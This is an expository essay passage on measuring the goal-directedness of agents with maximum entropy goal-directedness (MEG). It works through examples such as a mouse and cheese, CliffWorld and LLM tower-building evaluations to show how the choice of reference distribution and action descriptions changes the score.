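When an agent makes several decisions, "the most random policy" could mean the policy that maximizes the entropy of the whole history, including everything the environment does, or the one that maximizes only the entropy of the agent's choices. MEG takes the second meaning and uses Ziebart's causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each choice given what the agent knows at the time.

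For instance, suppose one door leads to a fixed room and another leads to one of eight rooms at random, and all the rooms are worth the same. Maximizing the entropy of the whole history sends the agent through the second door 8/9 of the time, because the environment adds randomness there. Maximizing causal entropy makes the doors equally likely. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the first effect "bonus entropy" and describes how it can draw a learned policy towards unpredictable places. Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), recommend causal entropy for this reason whenever the environment is random. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two methods coincide when the environment is deterministic. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning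 for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to very large populations of agents.

In an MDP we can find the models by working backwards from the last decision, a procedure called soft value iteration. The value of the last action is its expected utility. Before that, the soft value of action d in state s is

Q(s, d) = the expected value of [ utility now + (1/β) log Σ e^(βQ(s′, d′)) ],

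where s′ is the next state and the sum covers the actions d′ available there. At each step, the model then chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). An ordinary planner would use the value of the best next action instead of the logarithm of the sum. The sum also gives weight to the other actions, because an agent that makes mistakes does better where more of its options are good.

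Suppose an agent enters a left or a right room before choosing between two boxes. Both boxes in the left room contain a reward of 1, but only one box in the right room does. A perfect agent could enter either room. At β = 1, the soft value of the left room is ln(e + e) = 1.69 and that of the right room is ln(e + 1) = 1.31, so the model goes left 59% of the time.

As β grows without limit, that figure rises to 2/3, because the model becomes equally likely to take any of the three successful paths. (The paper's proof describes the limit as choosing uniformly among the best actions, which is generally right only for a single decision.) An agent that always finds a reward therefore has a MEG of ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29 nats, or 0.42 bits. Counting the four paths equally gives the same score.

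To find the best β, we use the derivative of the predictive accuracy with respect to β, which is the observed policy's expected utility minus the model's. We raise β if the agent does better than the model and lower it if the agent does worse. For the 80% mouse, a step size of 1 takes β from 0 to 0.6 and then to 0.66, and it converges to 0.69. The accuracy has only one peak, so we can't get stuck on a lower one. For a mouse that always succeeds, β grows without limit, but MEG converges to 0.69 nats.

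This calculation doesn't require an explicit causal diagram, but we have to be able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent aren't enough.

### When we don't know the goal

We often don't know what an agent might be trying to do. MacDermott et al. mention a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some way we can't specify. In such cases we choose a set of possible utility functions, calculate MEG for each, and take the highest value. For instance, we could allow every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese.

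If this set lets utility depend directly on the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it did. Yudkowsky and Kosoy deal with this problem by penalizing goals for the bits needed to describe them, but MEG has no such penalty. MacDermott et al. recommend choosing target variables that leave out the actions, such as the states of the environment.

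Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this settles what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and they see no general way to separate such goals without very precise definitions. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott et al. already concede much of this. They describe MEG as the evidence for goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean we chose the wrong variables.

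One theorem about maximum entropy goal-directedness helps somewhat with the choice. Suppose the agent's decisions can affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables. The agent is then at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target, because we can assign each value of the intermediate variables the expected utility it leads to. So we don't have to look further ahead than tomorrow to detect a plan for next week, as long as we include every variable the plan has to work through.

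### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott et al. tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right, but the other squares in the top row are a cliff. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Wind pushes the agent up one extra square with probability 0.3. For the version with an unknown goal, they used a small neural network to represent utility functions over squares, and averaged several runs.

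In the first experiment, they mixed random moves into the optimal policy, with a noise level ε from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Noise level ε | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes noisier, apart from a tiny rise at the end of the middle column. That rise might be real, because a policy that does slightly worse than random also gets a positive score.

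The gap between the columns is more surprising. At ε = 0.1 the agent still makes mostly optimal moves, but its MEG for the true reward is only 2.4 nats, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy. This is probably because mistakes near a cliff lose a lot of reward. MEG depends only on expected utility here, so a few falls can remove most of the MEG even if the agent's moves are far from random. A different utility function explains those moves much better.

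The second experiment used optimal policies but enlarged the goal region from one square to four, which makes the task easier.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott et al. report that MEG for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, since more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score does fall up to three squares, but it rises again at four. With the unknown goal, the score stays high throughout. The agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

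For one square, the score is lower with the unknown goal than with the known one. If the network could represent the true reward, its best utility function would score at least as high as that reward, so the search probably missed the best one. MacDermott et al. warn that their algorithm gives only a lower bound in such cases. They ran everything on a laptop and think larger problems may be intractable.

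### What other measures put in place of random action

Orseau and colleagues earlier compared two explanations of a system's behaviour. One is a mixture of "agents", each of which takes a best action for some goal most of the time and otherwise picks another action. The other is a mixture of "devices", which respond to their current input by a fixed rule, with some noise. They give the two explanations equal prior odds and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. The reference is therefore a family of simple mechanisms, which can adapt to the behaviour we observe.

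They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. In one case, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agents predicted this path better than the devices by 11.5 nats. Random choice among four moves would give the path a log probability of −66 ln 4, or about −91.5. Compared with random choice, the agents' advantage would have been about 19.5 nats, so the devices account for about 8 nats that would otherwise look like evidence of a goal.

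The difference matters more when the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps. The devices predict this better than the agents by 19.5 nats, so the triangle almost certainly isn't an agent pursuing one of the balloons. But suppose the circle consists of four squares in a block, and we apply MEG with an unknown utility function over squares. If we reward those four squares, the best model stays inside the block and predicts each move with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 for random action. Over 25 steps, that improvement alone adds up to about 17 nats. MEG would count the circling as goal-directed because its reference can't represent a simple habit.

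Orseau and colleagues' method gave a random walk of 100 steps a 0.92 probability of being a device. Uniform action would have predicted the walk better than either of the method's mixtures, with a log probability of −138.6, compared with −141.6 for the device mixture and −144.1 for the agent mixture. MEG uses uniform random action as its zero point, whereas Orseau and colleagues have to classify it as either a device or an agent.

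*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy uniformly at random, and the other picks a reward function uniformly at random and then a nearly optimal policy for it. The score is the probability of the observed policy under the second method divided by its probability under the first. The score measures whether the policy is good for many goals, without choosing one. A stricter version uses the random reward functions as the reference and compares them with "sparse" functions, which give reward in only a few places. But picking reward functions "uniformly at random" is subject to Bertrand's problem, because what counts as uniform depends on how the functions are parameterized.

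Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the ratio. In small environments with ten states and four actions, it relied most on whether a policy stays in the same state, which policies generated from rewards rarely do. They also fine-tuned the 2023 language model LLaMA-2-7B with training signals from one word fragment per text, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart by their internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the training leaves a recognizable trace, but it doesn't show that the models with the sparser signal pursue goals.

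Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar measures confuse goal-directedness with performance. This is fair for known utility functions in MDPs, where MEG depends only on expected utility. They keep random action as the zero point but change the top of the scale:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

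In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, which it picks from a larger set using noisy measurements of their heights. With five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose the model's towers average 16.5 cm, but tests of how well it measures single blocks suggest they could average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75, although it gets only 60% of the way from random to perfect.

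The definition specifies a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, but the simulations for this task use a tower of two randomly chosen blocks. A program that issued random commands would often measure or move blocks without ever finishing a tower. If it averaged 8 cm, the same model would score 8.5/9 = 0.94. The reference used in practice always builds a tower, which seems sensible, since otherwise almost any competent model would score close to 1.

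Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, typically because they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and all the models now have successors.

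More recent work has dropped random action as the reference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an optimal policy as it moves through grids towards a goal. They measure the share of its moves that are optimal, which falls as the grids get larger and more maze-like. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's mistakes were moves towards the key.

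Without a random baseline, these percentages are harder to compare between grids. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, so random moves would be right half the time, while in a narrow corridor they would be right only a quarter of the time. Another of their measures also uses the uniform distribution, comparing the model's choices with an optimal policy that chooses uniformly between equally good moves. If two moves are equally good, a model that always takes the same one makes no mistake, but it still differs from the optimal policy by 0.31 bits on this measure.

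Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs meant to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A model that heads for the wrong square because its map misplaces the goal may be pursuing the goal as consistently as one that arrives, but MEG for the true goal would give it a lower score. Probes make it possible to identify such cases, which none of the behavioural scores can do.

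## Does the score change when the same actions are described differently?

MEG's uniform reference raises the same problem for actions that Bertrand raised for chords. Acting "uniformly at random" means giving equal probability to every action on a list, and someone has to choose what goes on that list.

Consider again the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With two actions, "towards" and "away", its MEG is 0.19 nats. Now suppose it has three ways of going away (leading with its left paw, leading with its right paw, or hopping) that all end in the same place, and we list them separately. Random action now goes towards the cheese only a quarter of the time. The best model still goes towards it 80% of the time and divides the other 20% equally among the three ways of leaving, so the score is

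0.8 ln(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.067/0.25) = 0.67 nats.

If we instead list three ways of going towards the cheese and one of going away, the score is

0.8 ln(0.267/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) = 0.007 nats.

Somebody watching from across the room would see the same movements each time.

| Ways of going towards | Ways of going away | Random action goes towards | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.19 nats |
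| 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.67 nats |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.007 nats |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.055 nats |

With four ways of going towards the cheese, the mouse does exactly as well as it would by acting at random. With ten, it does worse than random, so the best model has a negative β and the mouse seems to be avoiding the cheese. If we instead add ways of going away, the score rises without limit.

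This happens even if the mouse doesn't use the three ways equally often, because the models treat equivalent actions alike and the score depends only on how often the mouse goes towards the cheese. Splitting every action into the same number of copies doesn't change the score either, because a mouse acting at random would still go towards the cheese half the time. The score changes only when some actions are split into more copies than others. For example, if the actions are "left" and "right" and we list "right" three times, the effects of the extra copies partly cancel because the cheese is on each side half the time, and MEG is 0.25 nats.

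### Does it help to call the score evidence?

MacDermott et al. warn that MEG can depend on which variables we choose and how finely we divide them, and that this applies to decisions as well as targets.

The score can change with the choice of target variable. Suppose a mouse can eat from four dishes, two of which contain cheese, and always eats from the same one of these two. If the target variable records only whether the mouse got cheese, its MEG is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the variable records which dish the mouse chose, and we allow any utility function over dishes, its MEG is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

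Suppose a language model always answers a question with "yes", the only right answer. If "yes" is one token in a vocabulary of 100,000, the model makes one decision and scores ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats. If it spells the word from an alphabet of 26 letters, it makes three decisions and scores 3 ln 26, or 9.8 nats.

MacDermott et al. recommend reading MEG as evidence, and this reading works well for the dishes. A record of which dish the mouse chose contains more information than a record of whether it got cheese, so it can provide more evidence.

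The reading works less well for the duplicated actions, because listing more names for the same actions adds no information about where the mouse went. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese in eight moves out of ten. With two actions, these moves are about 7 times as probable under the best model as under random action. With three ways of going away from the cheese and one way of going towards it, they are about 780 times as probable, and with the reverse, 1.07 times. Each comparison is correct, but "random action" is a different hypothesis each time.

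If the mouse has a separate nerve signal for each way of moving, and a mouse without goals would fire these signals equally often, then we have a reason to use four actions. We could test whether both conditions hold. But if a programmer happened to give one movement three names, a factor of 780 is evidence against a hypothesis that nobody had any reason to believe. So under the evidence reading, we know what the score means once we have a list of actions, but not which list to use.

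### Red buses and blue buses

Choice theorists met this difficulty more than sixty years ago. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its desirability v:

P(option) = v(option) / the sum of v over all the options.

For a single decision, MEG's models follow this rule with v = e^(βu). The rule implies that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

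The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960. In the usual version of his example, given by Blavatskyy (2023), a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by blue bus. We then add a red bus that differs from the blue one only in colour. Under Luce's rule, the traveller now takes each of the three with probability 1/3, so the probability of going by car falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But we would expect the car to keep its probability of 1/2 and the buses to share the rest, since a choice of bus colours gives the traveller no reason to drive less.

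Duplicate actions affect MEG in two places, because both the models and the uniform reference count each duplicate as a separate action. In the mouse example, we cancel the effect on the models by adjusting β until they go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The effect on the reference remains, because it has no adjustable number.

One repair is the "attribute rule" of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. The traveller first decides between car and bus, then between the red bus and the blue bus. This works if the options fall into clear categories.

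### Paths around an obstacle

A person who reaches for a cup can take any of infinitely many slightly different paths, which don't fall into categories. Robots often predict such movements by applying Luce's rule to paths, with v = e^R for a path that has reward R. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each path's weight by the number of paths like it:

p(path) ∝ e^R(path) / (the total similarity of all paths to this one).

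Suppose a car and two buses are equally attractive, the car has no similarity to either bus, and every option has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the buses also have a similarity of 1 to each other, the car keeps its probability of 1/2. If their similarity is 0.5, the car's probability is 0.43, and if their similarity is zero, it is back to 1/3.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each person saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path to the goal. The control group saw two equally long paths around the obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group also saw two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right path. Under Luce's rule, the share choosing the left path should fall to 23%, while under the similarity model it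 should stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

This result differs significantly from the prediction of Luce's rule but not from that of the similarity model. However, only 37 people saw the extra paths, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate drop. The test also treated 47.5% as exact, although it was estimated from about 40 people. If the true preference for the left path were 60%, Luce's rule would predict 33%, which is much closer to the observed 41%.

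With similarity weighting, exact duplicates would not change the mouse's score, and near duplicates would change it only slightly. But someone has to decide which features make two paths similar and how close the paths must be to count. Bobu and colleagues set this distance automatically, by fitting a smooth density to a sample of paths. The model returns to Luce's rule if the distance is tiny, because no two different paths are then similar, or if it is enormous, because all paths are then equally similar.

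They also studied how robots infer what people want. Under Luce's rule, the robot learns less from a movement if many similar movements were available, just as our mouse scored only 0.007 nats when it had three ways of reaching the cheese. In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of possible paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, similarity weighting gave more consistent conclusions from one demonstration than Luce's rule did with samples of up to 100 paths, but the advantage disappeared at 300. When the robot learned from all 12 demonstrations together, Luce's rule was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the test doesn't show which conclusions were more accurate.

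### Many ways to go right

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward while keeping its actions as random as possible. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, show how duplicate actions can make this fail. Their agent starts in the bottom right corner of a grid with four rooms and has 100 steps to reach the top left. It can go up, down or left, and has n identical actions that move it right. As n grows, an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, stops reaching the goal. It roams near the start because choosing evenly among its actions moves it right most of the time.

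With 35 copies of "right", a uniformly random agent goes right 92% of the time. If we used that agent as the reference, a step to the left would score ln 38, or 3.64 nats, when left is the only best direction, and a step to the right would score 0.08 nats when right is. With a single copy of "right", either step would score 1.39 nats.

Baram and colleagues repair the training by rewarding randomness in the agent's next state instead of in its action. When each action always has the same result in a given state, the bonus for an action is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state, so duplicates count as one action. To find duplicates, the algorithm learns to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after it. If several actions are plausible, they are probably equivalent. The repaired agent reached the goal in the four-room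 grid. In simulated robot control, the change helped a lot when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent.

If we merge exact duplicates, the mouse's score returns to 0.19 nats however many copies we list. But to merge them, we have to know what the actions do and decide when two effects are the same. If one of the three ways of reaching the cheese is a millisecond slower, a strict rule would keep it separate. Baram and colleagues use a threshold in one of their algorithms, so a small difference in an action's estimated probability can decide whether it counts as a duplicate.

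The result also depends on how many steps ahead we look. On an open grid, the four moves lead to four different squares, but the 16 possible two-step sequences lead to only nine, because "left, then up" ends where "up, then left" does and four sequences return to the start. An agent that always ends up two squares to the left scores ln 16, or 2.77 nats, if we count sequences, and ln 9, or 2.20 nats, if we merge those that end on the same square.

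### Continuous controls

MacDermott et al. define MEG only for variables with finitely many values. To apply it to a robot that can choose any speed, we could divide the range of speeds into small steps, but steps that are equal in one variable can be unequal in another.

Suppose a robot arm throws a ball at a fixed angle, and the ball lands in a long bin if it leaves the arm at 9 to 10 metres per second. The robot always succeeds. We can describe each throw by its speed or by its energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed. If landing in the bin is all that matters, MEG is minus the logarithm of the fraction of possible throws that succeed.

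| Fastest possible throw | Uniform over speed | Uniform over energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.30 nats | 1.66 nats |
| 20 m/s | 3.00 nats | 3.05 nats |
| 40 m/s | 3.69 nats | 4.43 nats |

The difference between the columns is the cube factory's problem again. The rows show a new problem, which is that a stronger motor raises the score even if the robot never uses the extra strength, just as room for more digits raised the printer's score. Speed gives the higher score in the first row, and energy does in the others.

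Training methods involve the same choice. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) note in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* that rewarding an agent for random actions is equivalent to penalizing it for departing from a uniform reference policy. A distribution that is uniform over speed is not uniform over energy, so a programmer who changes the control variable from speed to energy also changes which throws the penalty discourages.

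### The system's own average as the reference

We could take the reference from the system itself. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, train agents with a penalty for departing from a reference ρ that doesn't depend on the situation, and let the algorithm choose ρ as well as the policy. For a given policy π, the average penalty is smallest when ρ is the agent's average behaviour,

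ρ(a) = the sum over situations s of p(s) π(a|s),

where p(s) is how often the agent meets situation s. The average KL divergence that remains is the mutual information between situations and actions, which is how much we learn about the situation, on average, from seeing the action. The best policy for a fixed ρ is proportional to ρ(a)e^(βQ), so ρ takes the place of the uniform distribution in the exponential form that MEG's models have.

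Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted to improve training, not to score agents. They argued that with a uniform reference, an agent wastes effort on actions that are rarely useful. Their agent learned faster in a long corridor where the goal was always to the right, but did about as well as the other agents in a grid where it had to go left exactly once. They also reported significant improvements on 19 Atari games.

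Economists use the same mathematics, which they call "rational inattention", to model people for whom learning about their options takes effort. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay derive a generalized form of Luce's rule in which choices depend on prior beliefs as well as payoffs. Debreu's objection doesn't apply to this form, because someone who knows beforehand that two buses are identical gives them, together, the weight one bus would have had.

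Average behaviour has clear advantages as a reference for scoring. If the actions are "left" and "right", the mouse chooses each half the time on average, and the mutual information is again 0.19 nats. Listing "right" three times doesn't change that, provided that the mouse's choice among the copies doesn't depend on where the cheese is. The score is also the same whether we describe throws by speed or by energy, because mutual information is a KL divergence. The strength of the motor doesn't affect the score either, because throws that the robot never makes have no weight in its average behaviour.

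But if we call the mouse's actions "towards" and "away" instead, it scores zero, because it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time wherever the cheese is, so its average behaviour is the same as its behaviour in each situation. A uniform reference gives 0.19 nats under either pair of names. Using average behaviour as the reference therefore solves the problem of duplicates but makes the score depend on a choice of names that doesn't affect MEG.

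An agent also scores zero if it always does the same thing, however good that thing is. A mouse that always presses the one button that can give a prize has a MEG of 1 bit, but it scores zero here because it never departs from its own average. The score also depends on the mouse's surroundings. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats if the cheese is equally often on either side, but only 0.33 nats if it is on the right nine times in ten. These results would be reasonable for a measure of how much the mouse responds to what it sees, but they are a serious drawback in a measure of whether it pursues a goal.

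### The most informative actions

Another possible reference comes from work on empowerment. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya) describes empowerment as a way to motivate learning agents by encouraging them to visit states from which they can reach many others. An agent's empowerment is usually defined as the greatest mutual information between actions and outcomes that any distribution over actions can achieve. We could use the distribution that achieves this maximum as the reference for a score.

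Baram and colleagues show why this deals with duplicate actions. They split the randomness of the next state into a part that comes from the environment and a part that comes from the agent's choice of action. The second part, averaged over actions, is the mutual information between the action and the next state. It doesn't grow if the agent spreads its choices over actions that do the same thing.

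For the mouse, the most informative distribution gives probability one half to moving towards the cheese and one half to moving away, whichever list we use. The score doesn't depend on how each half is divided among equivalent actions, as long as every action gets some probability. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 nats in all three cases, and also when we call the actions "left" and "right". Unlike the agent's average behaviour, this reference doesn't depend on what the agent usually does, so the mouse that always presses the right button keeps a positive score.

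However, the score can fail when an action has a random outcome. Suppose the mouse has a third option that sends it towards or away from the cheese at random. Knowing that the mouse took this option doesn't help us predict where it will end up, so the most informative reference distribution gives the option probability zero. If the mouse ever takes it, the score is no longer meaningful.

On a continuous scale, the information in an action depends on how precisely we can measure its result. Bernardo chose reference priors in the same way, with an unknown quantity in place of the action and data in place of the result. If we measure the speed of the robot's throws with a small error that is the same at every speed, the most informative distribution is nearly uniform over speed, and with a top speed of 10 m/s the robot scores about 2.30 nats. If we instead measure where the ball lands, again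 with a small constant error, the most informative distribution is nearly uniform over distance. At a fixed angle and without air resistance, distance is proportional to energy, so the robot scores about 1.66 nats.

We also have to decide what counts as an outcome. If we record only where the mouse goes, its three ways of reaching the cheese are duplicates. If we also record whether it hopped and which paw it led with, those three ways have different outcomes. The most informative distribution then uses all four actions equally, and the mouse's score is 0.007 nats again.
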